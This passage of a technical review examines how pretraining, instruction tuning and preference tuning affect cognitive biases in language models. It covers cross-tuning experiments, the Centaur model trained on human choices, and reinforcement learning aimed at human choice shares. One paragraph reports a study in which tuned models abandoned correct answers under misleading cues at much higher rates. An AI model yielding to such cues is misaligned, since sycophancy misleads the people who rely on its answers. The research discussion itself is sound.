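| Mistral-7B, base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every tuned model scored higher than its base version on these measures, although a few differences, including T5's on the certainty effect, were not statistically significant. The decoy results were less consistent. Flan-T5 scored 0.20 when the decoy was meant to favour the cheaper product, but −0.18 when it was meant to favour the more expensive one.

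A base model can score near zero on a bias test without being rational. In the decoy test, base GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was, and a model that ignores a question's content can't show a bias in response to it. Among the GPT-3 models, the ones that judged arguments more accurately also had more belief bias, so some of the increase in bias may come from tuned models understanding the questions.

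Mistral's results also suggest that a base model can have a bias that the test misses. When Itzhak and colleagues added a few examples of unrelated choices to the prompt, such as one between a white and a black shirt, the base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's score without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low, so this explanation may not apply to them.

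The scores don't isolate the effect of RLHF either. Itzhak and colleagues treat text-davinci-002 as instruction-tuned and text-davinci-003 as the version with RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for the rise from 0.24 to 0.67. But OpenAI published few details about either model, and researchers disagree about whether text-davinci-002 was also trained with RLHF.

### Human-like errors before and after ChatGPT

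*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models on seven psychology experiments and recorded ten measures of behaviour, such as risk-taking and how strongly new evidence changed a model's beliefs. The models included GPT-4, text-davinci-003, Claude 1 and 2, PaLM 2 and many variants of LLaMA-2. On average, models with RLHF were 11.7% closer to the average person than models without it.

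This is weak evidence about RLHF because the two groups differed in other ways. Of the 24 models listed without RLHF or a similar method using AI feedback, 18 were LLaMA-2 variants, while the models with RLHF included GPT-4. Coda-Forno and colleagues also counted two Vicuna models as having RLHF, although their developers had trained them with supervised learning on conversations with ChatGPT.

Their results for LLaMA-2-70B and its chat version allow a more direct comparison. In one experiment, players earn more by inflating a balloon but lose everything if it pops. One version of the model never took a risk, and the other always risked everything. Tuning changed the model's behaviour completely, but neither version behaved like a typical person.

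*Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) compared the original, instruction-tuned and RLHF versions of GPT-3 davinci on grammar, judgments of whether sentences sounded acceptable, and knowledge of everyday events. The RLHF version's answers, including its mistakes, were the most like people's, and it was less certain where people disagreed more. Psych-201 gave the opposite result for language tasks. Contreras Kallens and colleagues tested only one model family, so their finding may reflect how OpenAI tuned it.

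Later OpenAI models made far fewer human-like errors. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) tested models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 on 150 puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The tempting answer for the camera's price is 40 cents, but the correct answer is 20 cents.

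| | Tempting wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
| text-davinci-003 | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

Text-davinci-003 fell for the trap more often than people did, even though it had been through RLHF, so RLHF does not always remove these errors. According to Hagendorff and colleagues, OpenAI made the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT by tuning text-davinci-003 further for chat. Something in that extra tuning probably explains why the two models performed differently. They suggest it was more elaborate RLHF or practice on similar puzzles, but call this speculation.

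Practice could be enough to improve a model's accuracy. On one type of puzzle, text-davinci-003's accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after it saw two solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 did not need to write out its reasoning, since it was about as accurate when told to give only the answer.

All four studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so they are mainly of historical interest. They also tested the models' own answers, not the models' predictions of other people's answers. Together they suggest that tuning can increase or reduce human-like errors, depending on the model and its training.

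### The cross-tuning experiment

Comparing a matched pair can't show whether instruction data creates a bias or brings out one the base model already had. To distinguish the two, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky trained new versions of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, for *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025).

The developers of both models had published their instruction data. OLMo's was Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, and T5's was Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The published tuned models had opposite biases. The tuned OLMo scored −0.13 on the certainty effect and −0.32 on belief bias for valid arguments, while the tuned T5 scored 0.17 and 0.50.

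To reduce the computation needed for training, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2.

#### Repeating the training with different random seeds

They first trained each base model on its own instruction data three times, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the added weights. Any difference between the three resulting models is therefore due to chance.

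Some of these differences were large. The three OLMo models scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. A researcher who trained only one of them could have reported a bias in either direction.

Averaging the three runs gave more stable results. The averaged scores correlated with the published tuned model's scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so the new models only roughly reproduced the overall pattern of biases.

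#### Swapping the data

Next, they trained OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. Together with the first runs, this made 12 new models, three for each combination of base model and dataset.

They tested the models for 32 biases. Two were the certainty effect and belief bias for valid arguments, and the other 30 came from a collection of workplace decisions. In one of these, a manager has to decide what share of the testing equipment to use for a new procedure. One version of the prompt first asks whether the manager intends to use more than 74%. If that number raises the model's answer, the model shows anchoring bias.

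Each model's 32 scores form a list, or vector, which gives the model a position in a 32-dimensional space. Models with similar biases are close together. The idea is easier to see with only two biases. The table gives the average scores across the three seeds:

| Base model and instruction data | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| OLMo, Flan | −0.07 | −0.23 |
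| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| T5, Flan | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The distance between the two OLMo rows is √(0.07² + 0.03²) = 0.08, and the distance between the two T5 rows is 0.05. The two Tulu-2 rows are 0.29 apart, and the two Flan rows are 0.38 apart. On these two biases, changing the base model made a much bigger difference than changing the data. But Itzhak and colleagues chose these biases because the published models differed on them, so the pattern could be weaker for the other 30 biases.

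#### Grouping the models

To compare all 32 biases, they divided the models into two groups, first by base model and then by instruction data, and measured how well each division fitted. One measure was the silhouette score. For each model, it compares a, the average distance to other models in the same group, with b, the average distance to models in the other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score for a division is the average over all models. It is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if they overlap.

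| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping by base model fitted the scores best and was the only one of these groupings to do significantly better than chance. It also did as well as the groups that a standard clustering algorithm found from the scores alone.

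The groups still overlapped a lot. Models built on different base models were, on average, only 12% further apart than models built on the same one. For instruction data, the difference was 4%. Pretraining mattered more than instruction data, but most of the variation between models came from other sources.

Itzhak and colleagues also ran the analysis with a separate score for each workplace scenario, about 6,000 per model. Grouping the models by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.066, and grouping them by instruction data gave 0.034. Both scores were significantly better than chance, so the instruction data also had a detectable effect.

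A similar pattern appeared in six models that other groups had made by fully finetuning Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a set of shared ChatGPT conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. This suggests that the main result doesn't depend on LoRA. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even the best division would have a 10% probability of arising by chance.

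### What cross-tuning can show

In a matched pair, the tuned model differs from the base model both in its biases and in how well it can answer in the required format. Mistral's certainty score shows how easily these two differences can be confused. Cross-tuning avoids this problem by comparing tuned models with each other.

Swapping the instruction data also separates its effect from that of the base model. Published models usually combine each base model with its developer's own data, so a difference between two of them could come from either. After a swap, a difference between two models with the same base can come only from the data or from chance, and the repeated runs show how much chance contributes.

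However, cross-tuning explains differences between tuned models and can miss an effect that tuning has on all of them. Suppose two base models have bias scores of 0.40 and 0.10, and training on either dataset lowers both by 0.10. The tuned models then score 0.30 or 0.00, depending on the base model. They still group perfectly by base model, although tuning made every model more rational. Tuning could therefore have a large effect and still produce the clustering result, as long as the effect is similar for both datasets.

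*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether misleading cues, such as a suggested answer, made models abandon correct answers. The rate rose from 5.3% in a base model to 57.7% after supervised tuning, so this bias is hard to describe as simply inherited from the base model.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found evidence that both pretraining and tuning contribute to bias in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Supervised tuning raised the overall share of biased responses from 17.8% to 35.8%. Biases that persisted when the question was reframed were more likely to favour the answer the base model already preferred, while less persistent biases more often came from tuning.

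In the cross-tuning experiment, "pretraining" covers several differences between the two base models besides the text they learned from. T5 has more parameters than OLMo, a different architecture, and a training task that involved filling in missing passages. The experiment can't show whether the text or one of these other differences gave the models different biases.

The experiment also does not test rational-agent bias directly, because the models made their own choices and there were no human answers to compare them with. Both base models are small and old by current standards.

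Itzhak and colleagues suggest that changing pretraining may reduce biases better than tuning for alignment, but they trained their new models with supervised instruction tuning only and did not test RLHF or any other form of preference tuning.

### Similar experiments with preference tuning

No published study appears to have repeated the cross-tuning experiments on cognitive biases with preference data. The closest experiments measured models' values instead. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on two instruction datasets, WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT) and Alpaca (artificial tasks). They then asked the models questions about topics such as immigration.

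Here the instruction data made a large difference. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training it on Alpaca raised that probability by only 1 point, and made supportive answers 15 points more likely. This is compatible with the cross-tuning result, because a model's opinions may be easier to change than its response to an anchor or a decoy.

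Preference tuning usually changed the answers less. On three topics, PPO and DPO changed the probability of a supportive, neutral or opposing answer by at most 20 points. A third method, SimPO, changed one of these probabilities by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller changes to standard datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers often express nearly the same values. When they created pairs whose two answers expressed different values, preference tuning could change the models' values substantially.

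The same reasoning applies to rationality. If the preferred and rejected answers recommend the same gamble, the pair does not directly train the model to favour gambles with higher expected value. Preference tuning could still do so indirectly, for example by rewarding answers that show a calculation.

The base model can also influence the reward. In RLHF, developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built from Llama and Gemma. The models scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. A Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest, while a Gemma-based model scored "Love" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

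Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original base models. It also persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related effect, in which reward models slightly favoured text written by their own base model, regardless of the preference data they were trained on.

These findings complicate the formula for preference tuning, which has separate terms for the reward and the reference model. If both come from the same base model, pretraining can affect the tuned model's answers through either one. Raters who prefer rational choices might therefore shift the answers of two models by different amounts, even if the models learn from the same ratings.

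## Training on what people choose instead of what they approve

Preference tuning trains a model to give answers that raters approve of, but developers can use similar methods to train it to predict what people choose. Supervised training on millions of choices from psychology experiments and reinforcement learning on gambles have both improved these predictions substantially. These results suggest that the fault in ordinary tuned models comes from the training target rather than from further training itself.

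### How Centaur learned from human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further trained on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset contains transcripts of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, mostly in tasks about learning and decision-making.

The training worked much like instruction tuning, except that the model learned to predict participants' responses instead of good answers. Only those responses counted towards the model's error. Psych-101 has about 24 tokens of text for every choice, so most of the text served only as context.

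Binz and colleagues used a version of LoRA, the method from the cross-tuning experiment. With its added weights, called an adapter, the output of a layer becomes:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here X is the layer's input, W is its original weight matrix, and α scales the adapter's contribution. L₁ and L₂ are the new matrices, which are long but only eight numbers wide. If W had 8,000 rows and columns, it would hold 64 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together would hold 128,000. The adapters increased the model's parameter count by 0.15%. One pass through the data took about five days on a single GPU, and longer training led to overfitting.

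The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and cognitive models, which are formulas psychologists developed for particular tasks. The scores are average negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
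| Repeated choices among three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For new participants, the improvement from 0.58 to 0.44 means that the typical probability given to a person's actual choice rose from 56% to 64%. Centaur also beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments that had such a model.

The logical reasoning test is the most relevant to rationality because its questions have correct answers. Binz and colleagues kept all logic problems out of the training data, but training on other kinds of human choices still improved predictions of people's answers. The score doesn't show whether Centaur predicted more mistakes than Llama did or only made less confident predictions.

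The later Psych-201 study, also by Binz and colleagues, is a broader test. On tasks that were not in its training data, Centaur's predictions improved by an average of d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10). The 95% range is roughly 0.08 to 0.48, so the gain is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. In the same study, ordinary instruction tuning worsened predictions by an average of 0.11. The two averages cover different experiments, but their opposite directions are good evidence that post-training doesn't have to make predictions worse.

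Some of Centaur's gain may come from learning the response format rather than human psychology. A base model can assign probability to words that aren't among the options, and training on millions of correctly formatted responses would fix that. Rescaling each model's probabilities over the valid options before comparing them would show how much of the gain remains.

Centaur also made all these predictions without reasoning first, but the bias that Liu and colleagues found in GPT-4o appeared only when the model used a chain of thought. Centaur's success therefore doesn't show whether training on human choices would remove that bias.

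### What critics of Centaur found

Much of the criticism concerns whether Centaur explains the human mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, and that the same approach could fit data from any domain, including data that didn't come from people. Another critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, still calls Psych-101 a valuable resource. A model can predict people without working as they do, so this objection matters more for psychology than for forecasting.

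*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) adds an experiment to the theoretical objection. The researchers told other language models about the structure of a two-stage learning task without training them on it. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. At least on that task, a model may not need training on human choices to predict them well.

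A different criticism is that Centaur relies on shortcuts. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. They changed the transcripts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw and did.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J.
- They removed everything except the participant's choices.

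Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks after either change to the instructions, and on two of the four when given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and instead uses statistical cues, such as whether a participant tends to repeat or alternate responses.

The results with choices alone are the strongest evidence for this. The other two changes keep the rewards and feedback, which a model could use to infer the task. The instruction to answer J is also a poor test of a model that predicts people, because the rest of the transcript shows a participant who doesn't follow it. Liu and Ding found that all three changes made Centaur's predictions worse, so Centaur does use the missing information. They say their results don't invalidate the general approach.

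The cognitive models were also at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants, whereas psychologists usually fit each person separately. Some of Centaur's lead could come from adjusting to the individual, which would be consistent with the earlier suggestion that language models predict people partly by continuing their patterns.

#### Predicting the next choice and simulating a person

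Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether Centaur could produce a whole session of human-like behaviour given only its own earlier choices. Predicting a person's next choice well doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines 100 times and switches machines five times, each time because the other one has started to pay more. A rule that assigns a 95% probability to repeating the last choice scores a negative log-likelihood of 0.20, far better than the 0.69 from guessing. But if the rule is used to generate choices, it switches at random, regardless of which machine is paying more.

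In a version of this game where the better machine changed halfway through, Centaur predicted the next choice better than the instruction-tuned Llama model did. These choices came from a simple learning formula, not from people. When the models played the game themselves, Centaur adapted to the change only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama adapted more successfully.

Centaur also failed to reproduce human behaviour on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes. It made many more errors than people, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning the correct one. Training on human choices can therefore produce a model that performs worse than people.

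On other tasks, Centaur performs too well to resemble a person. O'Grady (2025), in a news article for *Science*, reports that critics found it could recall more digits and react faster than humans can. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes similar results from tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues. If the digit result holds up, a model can learn human limits in the tasks it trained on but keep its own abilities elsewhere. Training a model on ordinary gambles might then leave its rational-agent bias in place for unfamiliar decisions.

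Binz and colleagues had already run their own simulations, with better results. In a slot-machine task, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people, and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on the same task and found that, unlike people, it didn't explore more when it had more choices left to make. The two groups measured different features of behaviour, which may explain part of the disagreement.

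More recent work gives some support to using Centaur as a simulator. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents used Centaur in place of participants in 50 experiments, with 25 simulated people in each. The study tested theories developed from such data on ten human experiments and reports that they can generalise to people. A simulator can therefore help generate ideas even if it behaves wrongly in some tasks.

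### A reward for matching human shares

Centaur's training was supervised, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning would also work when the target is human choices. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the choices13k gambles. The researchers started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, and asked it to reason step by step before estimating the share of people who would choose each option.

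In one of their examples, option A pays $27 for certain, while option B has a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. Option B has the higher expected value, at $31.70. Zhu and colleagues rewarded each estimate according to its distance from the human share:

reward = 1 − |predicted share for B − actual share for B|

An answer earned nothing from this formula if its two shares didn't add up to 100%. The model could earn up to 0.5 more for reasoning before it answered and using the right format.

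For each problem, the model wrote 12 answers. Training made answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 71% of people choose B, and consider just three of the answers:

| Predicted share for B | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.89 | +0.02 |
| 71% | 1.00 | +0.13 |
| 100% | 0.71 | −0.16 |

A model that predicts everyone will choose the option with the higher expected value is now at a disadvantage, even though most people do choose that option.

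This depends on comparing the model's estimate with the share of participants who chose an option, instead of with one person's choice. If 71% chose it and the reward were one minus the distance between the estimate and a randomly chosen participant's choice, counted as 0% or 100%, predicting 71% would earn 0.59 on average and predicting 100% would earn 0.71. Training would then push the model to exaggerate every majority, even though the data came from real people. Developers who want realistic variation therefore need a suitable reward as well as suitable data.

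Training on people's choices also makes the narrowing effect of reinforcement learning less harmful. Zhu and colleagues set β, the weight on staying close to the original model, to only 0.0001, which should concentrate nearly all the probability on the answer with the highest reward. In their setup, that answer is an accurate estimate of how people's choices divide, so it still includes the minority.

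### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised training

Zhu and colleagues also trained the same model with two supervised methods that did not include reasoning. Ordinary supervised training counted errors on the whole answer, while the Centaur-style version counted only those on the human shares. They repeated all three kinds of training on Gemma-2-2B, a smaller tuned model from Google. The table shows the squared error on 1,462 problems that the models had not trained on.

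| | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0148 | 0.0526 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 0.0144 | 0.0162 |
| Centaur-style supervised training | 0.0155 | 0.0163 |

Before this training, Qwen's error was 0.0694, which is worse than predicting 50% for every gamble. Reinforcement learning reduced the error by almost four-fifths, and the three versions of Qwen did not differ significantly. The best neural network from Peterson and colleagues, which used the payoffs and probabilities directly, had an error of 0.0113.

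The model's remaining error limits how biased it can still be. If it overestimated the share of people choosing the higher-value gamble by an average of b, its mean squared error would be at least b², so an error of 0.0148 means b is at most 12 percentage points. The same calculation allows up to 26 points for the original Qwen, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how much of its error was towards expected value.

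Reinforcement learning added the written reasoning, but it took 80 hours on four H100 GPUs, compared with about 5 hours on one A100 for each kind of supervised training.

### How the written reasoning changed

The trained model still calculated expected values, but it treated them as one influence on people's choices and then allowed for others. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the ideas in the trained model's reasoning. Expected value was the most common, with 6,495 mentions, followed by risk aversion (5,210), loss aversion (1,676) and the certainty effect (1,453).

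To test whether the reasoning affected the predictions, Zhu and colleagues removed the final estimate from each model's answer and had the other model complete it. The table gives the squared errors.

| | Original Qwen makes the estimate | Trained Qwen makes the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from original Qwen | 0.0694 | 0.0695 |
| Reasoning from trained Qwen | 0.0212 | 0.0148 |

The error depended almost entirely on which model had written the reasoning. Given the trained model's reasoning, the original Qwen achieved 88% of the improvement from training. The experiment may overstate the value of the arguments, because Zhu and colleagues removed only the formatted estimate at the end. If the reasoning already included an estimate, such as about 70% of people choosing B, the other model could have copied it.

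Even so, the result shows that written reasoning doesn't have to lead a model to predict rational choices, at least for gambles like those in the training data. Liu and colleagues' models worked out which option had the higher expected value and mostly predicted that people would choose it, while the trained Qwen's reasoning led to a realistic estimate of the share of people choosing each option. Zhu and colleagues also used a different prompt, which asked for the judgement of a psychological theorist and didn't say that the chooser wanted to maximise dollars. But Qwen got the same prompt before and after training, so the wording can't explain its improvement.

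Supervised training did not produce the same kind of reasoning. Zhu and colleagues asked the two supervised versions of Qwen to reason step by step and gave that reasoning to the original model, whose error stayed between 0.07 and 0.08. Yet both supervised versions predicted people well when they answered immediately. Developers who correct a model's immediate answers should therefore check separately whether the correction holds when the model reasons step by step.

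Approval ratings only weakly reflected these improvements, so a reward based on them would probably have taught the model much less about what people choose. Twenty volunteers, mostly researchers and graduate students, preferred the trained model's reasoning to the original model's in 61.5% of comparisons. GPT-4.1, acting as an expert judge, rated the trained model's answers only slightly higher at first, and its ratings fell a little towards the end of training.

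### Why the smaller model failed

Gemma's supervised versions predicted people's choices nearly as well as Qwen's, so Gemma, though smaller, could learn what share of people chose each option. It failed only when it had to reason its way to those shares. Zhu and colleagues found that it rarely calculated or compared expected values in its reasoning, and they think this explains much of the failure.

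If none of Gemma's 12 attempts at a problem includes a correct calculation, reinforcement learning has none to reward. Supervised training avoids this difficulty because it supplies the right answer directly. The result also suggests that calculating expected value is useful for predicting people, even though relying on it alone causes rational-agent bias.

Reinforcement learning could fail with Qwen too, even though the target was human behaviour. In early runs, the model calculated both expected values and then predicted an even split for every gamble. An even split was the most common human result in the data, so the prediction was often close. Different reward functions didn't fix this, but changing how the algorithm weighted the training problems did.

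### What the repair costs an assistant

A model that predicts people's mistakes well is useful to a researcher, but an assistant shouldn't start making those mistakes itself. Centaur's scores on general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning stayed stable or improved. Those benchmarks don't measure how well a model follows instructions, and no one appears to have published such a measurement for Centaur or for Zhu and colleagues' model. The nearest evidence is that Centaur didn't follow an instruction to answer J, but Liu and Ding didn't report whether the original Llama would have followed it.

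Other methods are designed to preserve variety more generally. Sorensen and colleagues' spectrum tuning trains a model on many tasks whose answers vary, including human judgements and random draws, so that it learns to match a distribution instead of finding one best answer. They report that the resulting models often match distributions better than both base and instruction-tuned models. GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that several good answers stay likely, which should help more with creative writing than with predicting people's mistakes.

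The clearest evidence of a drawback comes from İrsoy and colleagues, who partly reversed instruction tuning and found that their models lost some of their ability to follow instructions. The Psych-201 study calls for methods that keep both the accuracy of base models and the usefulness of assistants. One set of weights might not need to do both, because a developer could attach adapters like Centaur's to predict people's behavior and remove them for ordinary assistance.

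### Removing the bias without finding its source

Training on human choices can correct an error whether it came from pretraining or from later tuning. Centaur was trained from a base model, so its gains show that pretraining had left room for improvement, not that RLHF had introduced errors. Zhu and colleagues started from a tuned model, Qwen, but did not test its base version, so their success does not show whether Qwen's errors came from pretraining text, instruction examples or preference tuning.

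A control experiment in the same study is more informative about possible causes. Zhu and colleagues kept the model and training method the same but replaced the human shares with artificial ones, in which everyone chose the gamble with the higher expected value. Qwen's reasoning soon concentrated on comparing expected values and began to mention rational choice theory and all-or-nothing thinking. When the artificial people instead preferred gambles with fewer possible outcomes, the model learned to predict that preference and mentioned complexity more often.

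The control shows that post-training can make a model predict rational behaviour when such predictions are rewarded, but not that the rewards used in commercial RLHF have this effect. To test that, researchers could give two copies of one base model the same preference tuning, except that one copy's pairs would favour the answer raters approve of and the other's would favour the answer most people choose. If only the copy trained on approval then overestimated how often people follow expected value, training on approval would be the cause.
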